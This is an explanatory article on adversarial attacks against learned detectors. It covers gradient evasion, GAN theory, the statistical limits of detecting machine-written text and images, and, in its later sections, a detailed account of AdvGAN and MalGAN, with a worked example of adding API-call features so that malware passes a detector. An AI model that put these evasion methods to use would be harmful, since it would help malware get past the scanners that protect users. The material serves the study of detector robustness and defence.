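# Generative adversarial networks against learned detectors: attack, arms race and defence

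## How detectors and generative adversarial networks work

A learned detector is a model that uses patterns from labelled examples to separate the inputs someone wants to catch from those that may pass. Spam filters, malware scanners and network monitors have worked this way for years, and newer detectors look for synthetic images and machine-written text. An attacker can try to evade a detector by training a neural network, called a generator, to produce or alter inputs. The attacker runs these inputs through the detector and uses the results to adjust the generator until its output passes. This method borrows from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 design in which two networks train against each other, though the original purpose of GANs was to produce realistic samples rather than to evade detectors.

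### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors turn the input into a list of numbers, called features, compute a score from them, and compare the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write the score as a function g(x) of the feature vector x and treat an input as legitimate when g(x) is below zero. In their study of malicious PDF files, the features were counts of how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in the file.

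Suppose a mail server scans 10,100 attachments, of which 100 carry malware, and the detector gives each one a score between 0 and 1. With invented but plausible numbers, two choices of threshold might work out like this:

| Flag if the score is at least | Malicious files flagged (of 100) | Harmless files flagged (of 10,000) | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 500 | 95% | 5% |
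| 0.9 | 80 | 50 | 80% | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses almost no malware, but 500 of its 595 alarms are false. At 0.9, it misses a fifth of the malware and raises 130 alarms, 50 of them false. Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, so designers of malware detectors often set a high threshold to limit false alarms, as *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. A high threshold makes evasion easier, because a malicious file that scores 0.95 needs to lose only a little over 0.05 to fall below 0.9, but more than 0.45 to fall below 0.5. Since the threshold affects both detections and false alarms, a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

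### Adversarial examples and gradients

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers showed in 2004 that such inputs could fool linear spam filters. According to the taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025), two groups independently found in 2013 that following the gradient was an effective general method for creating them.

The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list with one entry per feature, giving the rate at which the score rises as that feature increases. Engineers use the same kind of gradient to train a network, but they take it with respect to the network's weights and then change the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input in a direction that lowers the score.

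Why should small steps be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answer with the simplest possible model, a weighted sum of n features. Shift every feature by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, ten features move the sum by 0.01, which is nothing. A thousand features move it by 1. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out; the attacker's changes all pull the same way. For networks that are not linear, the paper applies the same step to the gradient:

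η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the input x, J is the loss that training minimises, θ is the weights and y is the correct label. One classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised that rate to 99%. People can still read digits altered that much. The pattern of changes had no visible connection to the shapes of a 3 or a 7.

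Malware authors can make visible changes to a file as long as it still works. Removing an embedded object from a PDF without corrupting the file is difficult, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed their attack only to increase keyword counts. With each detector set to a false-positive rate of 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. Neural networks held up much better, but for a reason that offers defenders little reassurance. Their score was nearly flat far from the threshold, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack had no direction to follow.

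### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) sorts attacks into three levels by what they require.

An attacker with full, or white-box, access knows the detector's architecture and weights and can compute gradients exactly. Few attackers have this access, since companies guard their models. Researchers study the case mainly because it shows how a detector performs against the strongest possible attacker.

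With query access, or black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the replies. If the detector returns its score, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker has to search for the boundary between "flagged" and "passed". Even so, NIST reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also use the queries to train a substitute detector on the target's answers, then compute gradients from the substitute. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on just 100 labelled files, a fifth of the number used for the target, and evaded the target almost as often as with full access. However, their substitutes had the same features and the same type of model as the target, which a real attacker would have to guess.

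In the transfer-only case, the attacker makes adversarial examples against other models, without querying the target, and submits them in the hope that the target makes the same errors. Fenaux and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat, because secrecy prevents full access to the target and query limits weaken most query attacks, while a transfer attack contacts the target only once, to deliver its payload. However, *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed.

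How well attacks transfer depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the target. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers, some of them hardened against adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, attacks made on ordinary models cut the accuracy of ordinary targets by about 49 percentage points more than attacks made on hardened models did. Against hardened targets, attacks made on hardened models did better, but only by a few points. These were general image classifiers, not detectors of anything harmful, so the size of the effect may not carry over to such detectors.

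The literature uses the term "transfer" inconsistently. NIST discusses substitute detectors under transfer even when the attacker trains them by querying the target, whereas *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reserves the term for attacks that send the target no queries. A "black-box" result can therefore involve no queries or a great many.

### The generative adversarial network

The methods so far alter one input at a time. Training a generator instead yields a network that can produce any number of inputs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They wanted a network whose output follows the same distribution as a collection of real data.

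Their generator G takes a vector of random numbers z and maps it to a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes a real or generated sample and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the sample is real. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The discriminator is a detector of the kind described above with its scale reversed, so a high number means "genuine". Goodfellow (2016) notes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the discriminator is trained like any two-class classifier, with label 1 for real samples and 0 for generated ones.

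A single value function ties the two together:

min over G, max over D:  V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first E is an average over real samples x, and the second is an average over random inputs z. If the discriminator gives real samples 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, V is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21. If it gives everything 0.5, V drops to about −1.39. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it. The paper proves that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the only solution is a generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly.

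In practice the two take turns:

1. Draw a batch of random vectors z and a batch of real samples, and change the discriminator's weights a little in the direction that raises V. Repeat this k times; the original experiments used k = 1.
2. Draw a fresh batch of random vectors and change the generator's weights a little in the direction that lowers V, leaving the discriminator as it is.
3. Go back to step 1.

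Step 2 uses the gradient described on the previous pages. It runs backwards from the discriminator's output to the sample, exactly as in an attack on a single input, and then continues to the generator's weights. The generator never receives a real sample, so it learns about the data only through the discriminator. For this reason, Goodfellow suggests in his tutorial that "teacher" may describe the discriminator better than "adversary".

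Early in training this arrangement tends to stall, because the generator's samples are poor, the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the gradient almost disappears. The discriminator's last step converts a raw score a into a value between 0 and 1, D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, so when D is 0.01 the generator gets a signal of size 0.01, just when it has the most to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The slope of that expression is 1 − D, or 0.99 in this case, which is nearly a hundred times as strong. The change has no deeper theoretical motive, and one value function no longer describes the whole game, but the two versions have the same end point. The same problem protected the neural networks in the PDF experiment, because a very confident detector gives an attacker little useful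 signal until the attacker finds a better way to get one.

Two further weaknesses of GANs matter for evasion. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) describes mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the variety in the real data because that part is enough to confuse the discriminator. This is a failure for someone who wants a faithful model of the data, but an attacker may not mind, since one kind of input that passes is often enough. The second weakness causes attackers more trouble. The gradient has to flow through the sample, so a generator needs some workaround to produce words or program instructions, which cannot change smoothly as pixels can.

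### Imitation and exploitation

A generator can defeat a detector in two ways. It can imitate the harmless class so well that nothing is left to detect, or it can exploit the errors of one particular detector. In the second case, the output still differs from harmless inputs, perhaps obviously, but that detector misclassifies it as harmless.

Biggio and colleagues produced both effects with one attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The task was to change a 3 until the classifier took it for a 7, which here played the part of the legitimate class. The attack minimised

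g(x) − λ · p(x)

where p(x) estimates how densely genuine 7s lie around the altered image x, and λ sets the weight of that term. With λ at zero, only the score counted. It fell quickly, and the classifier accepted an image that bore only a weak resemblance to a 7. With λ at 10 the score fell more slowly and the image turned into a recognisable mixture of 3 and 7.

An attack can evade a detector without imitating harmless examples, because training constrains the detector's score only where there are training data. Elsewhere the score can take almost any value, and the detector will classify some of those regions as harmless. Adding an imitation term to the attack on the linear PDF detector meant that more changes were needed to evade it. The term was essential against neural networks, however, because it gave the attack a direction to follow where the score was flat. A practical attack may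 well need to combine imitation with directly lowering the detector's score.

The difference matters a lot to a defender. If a generator exploits a detector's errors, the defender can collect its output and retrain the detector to correct them, at least until the attacker finds another error. The same output may also fail against a different detector. If the generator imitates harmless inputs completely, retraining achieves nothing, because any rule that flags the generated inputs flags harmless ones at the same rate. Complete imitation is often impossible, though. A malicious PDF has to contain a working exploit, which harmless PDFs do not, whereas a synthetic portrait doesn't need to contain anything that real portraits lack.

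The training set-up affects whether a generator learns to imitate harmless data or only to exploit a detector's errors. In a GAN the discriminator keeps learning, so an error that the generator exploits in one round tends to be gone a few rounds later, which pushes the generator towards imitation. A deployed detector usually stays fixed while the attacker trains against it, so nothing drives the generator beyond the first gap it finds unless the attacker separately trains it to resemble harmless data. MalGAN and AdvGAN adapted the GAN for early attacks on malware detectors and image classifiers, respectively. Even a proper GAN is not guaranteed to imitate its training data. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that training can appear successful while the generated distribution remains far from the real one. Passing a detector is therefore weak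 evidence that a generator's output resembles the harmless class. A better check is to train a new detector on that output and see whether it can tell the two apart.

### Generators other than GANs

GANs are no longer the usual general-purpose generators. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, surpassed them in quality and diversity soon after 2020, according to the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). Most leading text-to-image systems now use diffusion, according to *From Inpainting to Layer Decomposition* (2025). Autoregressive models, which build their output piece by piece and also underlie today's language models, have been gaining ground in images too. *DFBench* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of fake images, includes them among the generators that detectors now have to handle. GANs are still faster, which matters when an attacker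 has to generate samples repeatedly during training. They produce a sample in one pass, while a diffusion model may need tens or hundreds of network evaluations.

The attack needs a generator that the attacker can adjust and some feedback from the detector to guide the adjustments, so it does not depend on the GAN architecture. Already in 2018, *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, to alter Windows program files until a malware detector no longer flagged them.

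## What a perfect imitation would do to any detector

Goodfellow and colleagues began their proof about GANs of unlimited capacity by finding the best possible discriminator against a given generator. Much the same reasoning shows that every detector has limits, whatever its design or the kind of generator it faces.

### The best possible discriminator

Hold the generator fixed. Write p_data(x) for the probability of a sample x in the real data and p_g(x) for its probability in the generator's output. The value function V is then a sum over all possible samples (for continuous data, an integral):

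V(D, G) = Σ [ p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x)) ]

A discriminator of unlimited capacity can take any value at any x, so each term has its own maximum, independent of the rest. Each has the form a·log y + b·log(1 − y). The slope of that expression, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero at y = a/(a + b), and so the optimal discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The optimal discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to an image that is three times as likely under the real data as under the generator. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues later proved in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) that no other discriminator does equally well, provided the generator gives every sample some probability.

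Putting D* back into the value function gives

max over D:  V(D, G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With m(x) as the average of p_data(x) and p_g(x), it is

JSD = ½ Σ p_data(x) · log(p_data(x)/m(x)) + ½ Σ p_g(x) · log(p_g(x)/m(x))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions is zero when they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when no sample can come from both. A generator trained against the best discriminator therefore minimises this divergence, although nobody computes it during training. The generator's objective reaches its minimum of −log 4, about −1.39, only when the two distributions match exactly. Then p_data(x) equals p_g(x) and the best discriminator's output, D*(x), is 1/2 for every x, so it can only guess.

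### From discriminators to all detectors

An exact match is an extreme case, and a defender will want to know what a near match costs. Total variation distance (TV) gives the answer in terms of error rates. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV = max over events A:  |p_g(A) − p_data(A)|

Any detector divides inputs into those it flags and those it passes. Let A be the event "the detector flags this input". Then p_g(A) is the detection rate and p_data(A) is the false-positive rate, and by definition they cannot differ by more than TV:

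detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

If half the inputs are generated, accuracy is 1/2 plus half the gap between the two rates, so

accuracy ≤ (1 + TV)/2

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same limit from the overlap between the distributions. An ideal detector picks the likelier source for each input, so it is wrong whenever an input came from the less likely source. Its error rate is (1 − TV)/2. This detector flags exactly the inputs to which D* gives less than 1/2, so the optimal discriminator is also the most accurate detector, and better engineering can bring other detectors closer to its accuracy but not beyond it.

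If the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated inputs is 0.2, a detector's accuracy is at most 60% when the two classes are equally common, and its detection rate is at most 21% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are generated, such a detector raises at most 21 correct alarms and about 99 false ones. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a detector that flags nothing is right 99% of the time. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that when generated inputs exactly match the real distribution, no detector can beat always guessing the more common class.

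The 21% figure is a ceiling, and how close a detector can come to it depends on how the generated samples differ from real ones. Suppose one generator leaves an unmistakable flaw in a fifth of its samples and imitates perfectly otherwise. Flagging the flaw catches 20% of its samples with no false alarms. Suppose another generator gives 60% of its samples an ordinary trait that 40% of real samples have, with no other difference. TV is again 0.2, but to keep its false-positive rate at 1%, a detector can flag only one in forty of the samples with the trait, so it catches 1.5% of the generated ones.

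### The limit for machine-written text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this reasoning to language models and stated their result in terms of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the detector's threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random generated text higher than a random human-written one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

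The curve can never rise above the false-positive rate plus TV, or above 1. The area under that ceiling is the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest accuracy, equal classes | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 6% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 21% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 0.88 |
| 0.89 | 94.5% | 90% | 0.99 |

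The last row comes from an example in the paper. Someone checking for plagiarism might want to catch 90% of generated essays while accusing 1% of honest students, and even this requires distributions that barely overlap. AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is, since one with an AUROC of 0.99 may still miss one generated essay in ten at that false positive rate.

The bound is elementary and undisputed. The forecast that detection will keep getting harder is more contentious. It assumes that better language models come closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues offer two experiments in support. In the first, they trained small networks of several sizes on artificial sequences of three tokens (words or pieces of words), for which they could compute TV exactly. In the second, they compared human-written web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from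 2019. There are far too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group. In both experiments, TV fell as the models grew. But five groups preserve very little of what distinguishes one text from another, so the true distances in the second experiment could be much larger than the estimates.

### More evidence from the same source

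Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied the next month in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the bound but objected to applying it to a single text. A social-media account suspected of being a bot may have hundreds of posts, which a detector can judge together.

Their proof uses a simple counting test. Let δ be the TV for a single text, and let A be the set of texts on which the two distributions differ most. A human text falls in A with some probability p, and a generated one with probability p + δ. Collect n independent texts from one source, count how many fall in A, and call the source a machine if the share exceeds p + δ/2. The probability of error, in either direction, is at most

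exp(−nδ²/2)

With δ = 0.2, 231 texts are enough to bring both error rates below 1%, whereas a single text allowed a detection rate of 21% at best. With δ = 0.02, the test needs about 23,000 texts, because the number needed is proportional to 1/δ². These numbers are sufficient even in the least favourable case, and fewer texts can be enough in others. For the generator with a flaw in a fifth of its output, 21 texts are enough, since the chance that none of them has the flaw is 0.8²¹, or just under 1%.

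The experiments support this. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that the AUROC of the best possible detector rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for runs of six words. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because long runs of words seldom repeat, so two small samples of human text would also seem to have little in common. Their trained detectors avoid this problem, and the AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs from the same source.

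They also question whether better models must resemble people more closely. A model that helps people with moderate English write well may produce better text than they do, and a detector could use that difference.

Even a teacher with only one essay has more evidence if the essay is long. *Limits of Deepfake Detection* made a similar argument for GAN images in 2019, treating the million or so pixels of an image as independent samples. For text, *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) derives the minimum length needed for a given pair of error rates. This length grows with the inverse square of the average difference per token. If a new model halves that difference, the detector needs four times as much text, and moving the threshold cannot make up for it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that the errors of its test shrink exponentially with length, and that for some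 pairs of models no test can do better.

These results need assumptions about how evidence accumulates. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent of each other, as are neighbouring sentences. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, but it then requires more of them. Schnell points out that extra text can never make the best detector worse, but that its error is not guaranteed to fall to zero without further assumptions.

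### Edited text and many writers

Later work has found conditions under which even unlimited length does not help. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) considers text in which each token comes from the language model with probability 1 − ε and from an adversary with probability ε. The adversary can choose its tokens based on everything written so far.

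The outcome depends on how strongly the model over-uses any token compared with a human writer. For each writer the detector must tolerate, find the largest ratio, over all contexts and tokens, of the model's probability to the writer's. Let r be the smallest of these ratios, which belongs to the writer the model resembles most. Detection is impossible at any length if

ε ≥ 1 − 1/r

Suppose r is 2 and the adversary supplies half the tokens. The model then contributes no more to each token's probability than the human writer would assign it. The adversary can choose its tokens to make up the difference, so the text follows that writer's distribution exactly. If the adversary supplies less than half, a suitable test has error rates that approach zero as the text grows.

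The boundary may be high in practice, since r rises to 10 and the boundary to 90% if the model over-uses even one token tenfold in a single context. An adversary would also need to know the writer's distribution in detail, which ordinary editors do not. The theory also assumes that each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text. It suggests limiting how far any one token can pull the total score towards "human". When Li and colleagues replaced 20% of generated text with human passages in random places, limiting each token's pull raised the detection rate of one detector, Binoculars, by 27 percentage points at a target false-positive rate of 5%.

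Even without an adversary, detection is difficult because human writing has no single distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) works out the consequences for a university. If no student may face a false-positive rate above 1%, the student who writes most like the model limits the detection rate. If that student's writing is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from the model's, the detector can catch at most 6% of generated essays. Suppose instead that a tenth of students write within 0.05 of the model and the university insists on a detection rate of 80%. The false-positive rate averaged over all students is then at least 7.5%, so if 10,000 honest students each submit one essay, the university should expect at least 750 false accusations. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured these distances for real students.

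The total variation distance (TV) between real and generated data is hard to measure because a detector's accuracy gives only a lower bound. If a detector reaches accuracy a on equally sized classes, TV must be at least 2a − 1, so 90% accuracy proves a TV of at least 0.8. Garland stresses that a detector that does no better than chance proves nothing, because a better one might succeed.

### Why trained generators fall short

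Most generators probably do not come near a perfect imitation. Goodfellow and colleagues proved their result for arbitrary distributions, but a real generator can produce only those that its architecture and weights allow. Biau and colleagues call an exact match a very special case, because the data in real applications are usually too complex for any setting of the weights to reproduce.

The discriminator also has limits. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* shows that it can barely distinguish real data from the output of a generator that has memorised enough real samples and returns one of them at random. For any particular discriminator, the average score on m memorised samples will be close to the average over all real data, just as a poll of a few thousand people comes close to the national average. A network with p weights can form only a limited variety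 of discriminators, so a large enough m makes the two averages close for all of them at once. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, m has to be about p/ε², where ε is the largest gap in average score that any of these discriminators can still find.

For a discriminator with a million weights and a gap of 0.1, that comes to roughly 100 million samples. It is a long list, but a negligible share of all possible photographs. TV between the list and the real distribution is practically 1, since a detector with a copy of the list could flag everything on it and almost nothing else. Yet the discriminator can barely tell the two apart. Giving it more real samples to train on does not help, because the obstacle is its size. The paper also proves that a mixture of a limited number of generators can hold such a discriminator to guessing, whatever the real data look like. An output of 1/2 everywhere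 therefore signals a perfect match only when the discriminator is unlimited. With real networks it may just mean that the discriminator is too small. (Whether training settles down at all is a separate problem.)

A generator that has beaten its own discriminator may still fail against an independent detector, which can be larger or use different features. Aczel and colleagues trained a diffusion model on each of 19 image collections, then trained separate discriminators on its output. A fine-tuned network with 11 million weights was almost perfect on most of the collections, so these generators had left plenty of traces.

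Accuracy was lowest for the simplest collections, which the generators had learned almost completely. It also fell for the most varied ones, but mainly among the small discriminators. Larger ones still did well, so the fakes contained evidence that the small networks had missed. Higher resolution also helped. Every discriminator did very well on medical scans of 128 by 128 pixels, whereas most had struggled at 32 by 32. The test favoured the detectors, which trained on output from the same generator they had to catch, and the generators were modest by current standards. The results show that generators can remain well short of the limit, but are weak evidence of how far the best ones are from it today.

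### Authenticity and harm

A perfect imitation most threatens detectors of authenticity, which have to establish where an input came from. Malware detectors have an advantage, because an attack must contain something harmful. If every malicious program in a collection steals passwords and no harmless program does, the total variation distance between the two classes is 1, and no generator can lower it without making the malware useless. But some attacks overlap with legitimate activity. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may send the same network traffic as the account's owner.

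A TV of 1 means that a perfect detector exists in principle, but real detectors work from features rather than from the program's full behaviour. Computing features can erase differences between programs but can't create them. TV in feature space (the number vectors the detector computes) is therefore at most as large as TV in problem space (the programs themselves), and it may be far smaller. In the earlier PDF example, if an attacker could pad malicious files until their keyword counts followed the same distribution as those of harmless files, every detector based on those counts would do no better than guessing. A detector that opened the file and monitored what it did could still catch the attack. But the attacker has to keep the exploit working, which restricts the counts the padded files can have.

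## Training a generator to defeat a particular detector

Most attackers need to fool only one detector, and they can train a generator to exploit whatever errors it makes. The training method depends on whether they have full access to the detector or can only query it.

### AdvGAN: full access during training

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) described the full-access method, which they called AdvGAN, in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. They attacked image classifiers with ten or more classes, but the method also applies to detectors, where the attacker's target class is "harmless".

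The generator takes an image x and outputs a change G(x) of the same dimensions, and the adversarial example is the sum x + G(x). Because x is a real image, the sum looks real unless the change spoils it, whereas an ordinary GAN generator produces a whole image from random numbers.

Two other networks then process the sum. One is the target classifier f, whose weights stay fixed. The other is a discriminator D, which trains alongside the generator to tell altered images from unaltered ones. The generator minimises

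L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv measures how far the target is from choosing the attacker's class t. In the experiments, it was the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, with negative values set to zero. Once t has the highest score, L_adv is zero, and raising t's score further does not reduce it.

L_GAN is the value function of an ordinary GAN, with altered images in place of invented ones:

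L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

The generator lowers it by producing altered images that the discriminator takes for real. (For stability, the experiments used a version with squared errors instead of logarithms.)

L_hinge keeps the change small:

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

The length of the change, ‖G(x)‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Changes shorter than c incur no penalty, and beyond c the penalty grows linearly with the length. The experiments also capped the change to any single pixel, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST's handwritten digits and at 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10's small photographs.

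The weights α and β set how heavily the loss penalises unnatural-looking output and exceeding c. With both at zero, the generator could change the image in any way the target accepts, up to the cap. Xiao and colleagues do not report the values they used, which makes their results harder to reproduce.

They tested what the terms contribute. On MNIST, the success rate was 98.3% with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% when they also replaced the hinge with a plain penalty on the length of the change. The last drop is probably because a plain penalty applies to every change, however small, and so always works against L_adv, while the hinge penalises only changes longer than c.

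The benefit of the discriminator is more surprising, since an extra demand on the generator ought to make it less successful. Xiao and colleagues suggest that altered images fool the target more often when they are closer to real ones. The discriminator may also help by supplying a gradient where the target's score is flat, as the imitation term did in the PDF experiment. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations. It gives one figure per variant, without repeated runs, on an easy image dataset.

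AdvGAN was very effective against undefended classifiers. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) lists AdvGAN's success rates as 94.7% and 99.3% on two CIFAR-10 networks. Xiao and colleagues also altered 100 larger photographs, changing no pixel by more than 0.01, and got every one classified as a randomly chosen wrong class. They then showed crowd workers each photograph next to its altered copy and asked which was more realistic. The workers picked the altered copy 49.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Adversarially trained classifiers resisted AdvGAN far better.

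The main advantage of a trained generator is speed. AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds. The single gradient step of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took 0.06 seconds for the same number, and an attack that optimised each image separately took more than three hours. These times exclude training the generator. AdvGAN also needs the target's weights only during training, while a gradient attack needs them for every new image. An attacker who briefly had access to a model could therefore keep using the generator until the defender replaced the model.

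### MalGAN: training on verdicts

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, had already studied a harder case, in which the attacker submits programs to a malware detector and learns only whether it flags them. The attacker knows which features the detector uses, but not what kind of model it is or its weights. Hu and Tan argue that an attacker could work out the features by editing a program's list of imported functions and watching when the verdict changes.

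Their system, MalGAN, describes each program by 160 binary features. Each feature is 1 if the program calls a particular function of the operating system and 0 if it does not. The attacker cannot change these at will. Malware that loses its call to WriteFile can no longer write files and may stop working, whereas an extra call that does nothing useful is usually harmless to it. MalGAN therefore only adds features:

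1. The generator receives the malware's feature vector m and ten random numbers z, and outputs 160 numbers o between 0 and 1. The random numbers allow it to make several variants of the same program.
2. Rounding turns each number above 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0, which gives a binary vector o′.
3. The altered vector is m′ = m OR o′. It has a 1 wherever m or o′ has one, so every original feature survives.

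Rounding blocks the gradient. If the generator raises an output from 0.30 to 0.31, the rounded value stays at 0 and nothing downstream changes. When updating the generator, MalGAN therefore replaces the rounded vector with max(m, o), the feature-by-feature maximum of the program's features m and the generator's output o. If the program already has a feature, the maximum is 1 regardless of the output, and no gradient passes. If the program lacks it, the maximum equals the output and the gradient passes unchanged. However, this means the generator trains on vectors that no program can have, so an output of 0.4 may reduce its loss even though it is later rounded to 0.

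A gradient also needs a detector that can supply one, and the target returns only verdicts. MalGAN trains a substitute detector for this purpose, a small neural network whose output D(x) is the estimated probability that x is malware. Its training data are altered malware and a collection of harmless programs, all labelled by the target. Its loss is

L_D = −E[log D(x)] over programs the target flags − E[log(1 − D(x))] over programs the target passes

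The true labels play no part. If the target passes a malicious program, the substitute has to learn to pass it too, because the target's errors are exactly what the attacker wants to copy. The generator then minimises

L_G = E[log D(max(m, o))]

In each round, the attacker alters a batch of malware, adds a batch of harmless programs, gets the target's verdicts on both, updates the substitute, and then updates the generator.

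MalGAN uses the alternating training of a GAN but replaces the usual discriminator with a substitute detector, which learns how the target detector classifies programs rather than whether they are real. The design aims to exploit the target, and any resemblance to harmless programs is incidental because no term in the loss rewards it. The loss also does not limit how many features the generator may add. Hu and Tan even count it as an advantage that the generator can move its output far from the target's training data.

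### A detector with four features

As a small example, suppose a detector has four binary features with weights (2, −1.5, −3, 2) and a bias of −1. It sums the bias and the weights of the features present, then converts the total a into a score 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). A malicious program has the feature vector (1, 0, 0, 1), and the attacker may add the second feature, the third, or both.

| Features added | Vector | Sum | Score |
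|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Second | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Third | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both | (1, 1, 1, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the program passes once it has both additions. It still contains everything that made it suspicious, but the additions outweigh that.

Suppose the substitute matches this detector exactly and the untrained generator outputs o = (0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2). The smooth vector max(m, o) is then (1, 0.4, 0.6, 1), with a sum of 0.6 and a score of 0.65. For each feature the program lacks, the gradient of log D with respect to the generator's output is (1 − D) times the feature's weight, which gives −0.53 for the second output and −1.06 for the third. The gradient is zero for the first and fourth because the program already has those features. The next updates therefore raise the second and third outputs. When the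 second passes 0.5, rounding produces (1, 1, 1, 1) and the score drops to 0.18.

For the original program, the factor 1 − D is only 0.05, so the generator's gradient is weak early in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had avoided this problem by changing their generator's loss, but Hu and Tan used the original form with the scale reversed. This did no visible harm, perhaps because their training method, Adam, rescales small gradients.

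### Results against six malware detectors

Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs from a sharing website, about 30% of them malware, and trained six kinds of detector. They trained MalGAN and the target detector on the same programs in one experiment and on separate sets in the other, which is closer to a real attack. The detection rates below are for malware that neither MalGAN nor the detector was trained on.

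| Target detector | Shared data: before | Shared data: after | Separate data: before | Separate data: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
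| Vote of all five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

The decision tree and the random forest, a collection of such trees, resisted the attack slightly better than the others. A tree checks one feature after another, so its score changes in jumps that are harder for a neural network to copy. The other three have smoother scores and form a majority in the vote.

These rates are so low that the task may have been easy. Hu and Tan give no false-positive rates, so readers cannot tell how strict the detectors were. They also did not test a generator that adds features at random, which might also evade some detectors if it can add as many as it likes. And they altered only feature vectors, so it is unclear whether a working program could have the features MalGAN chose.

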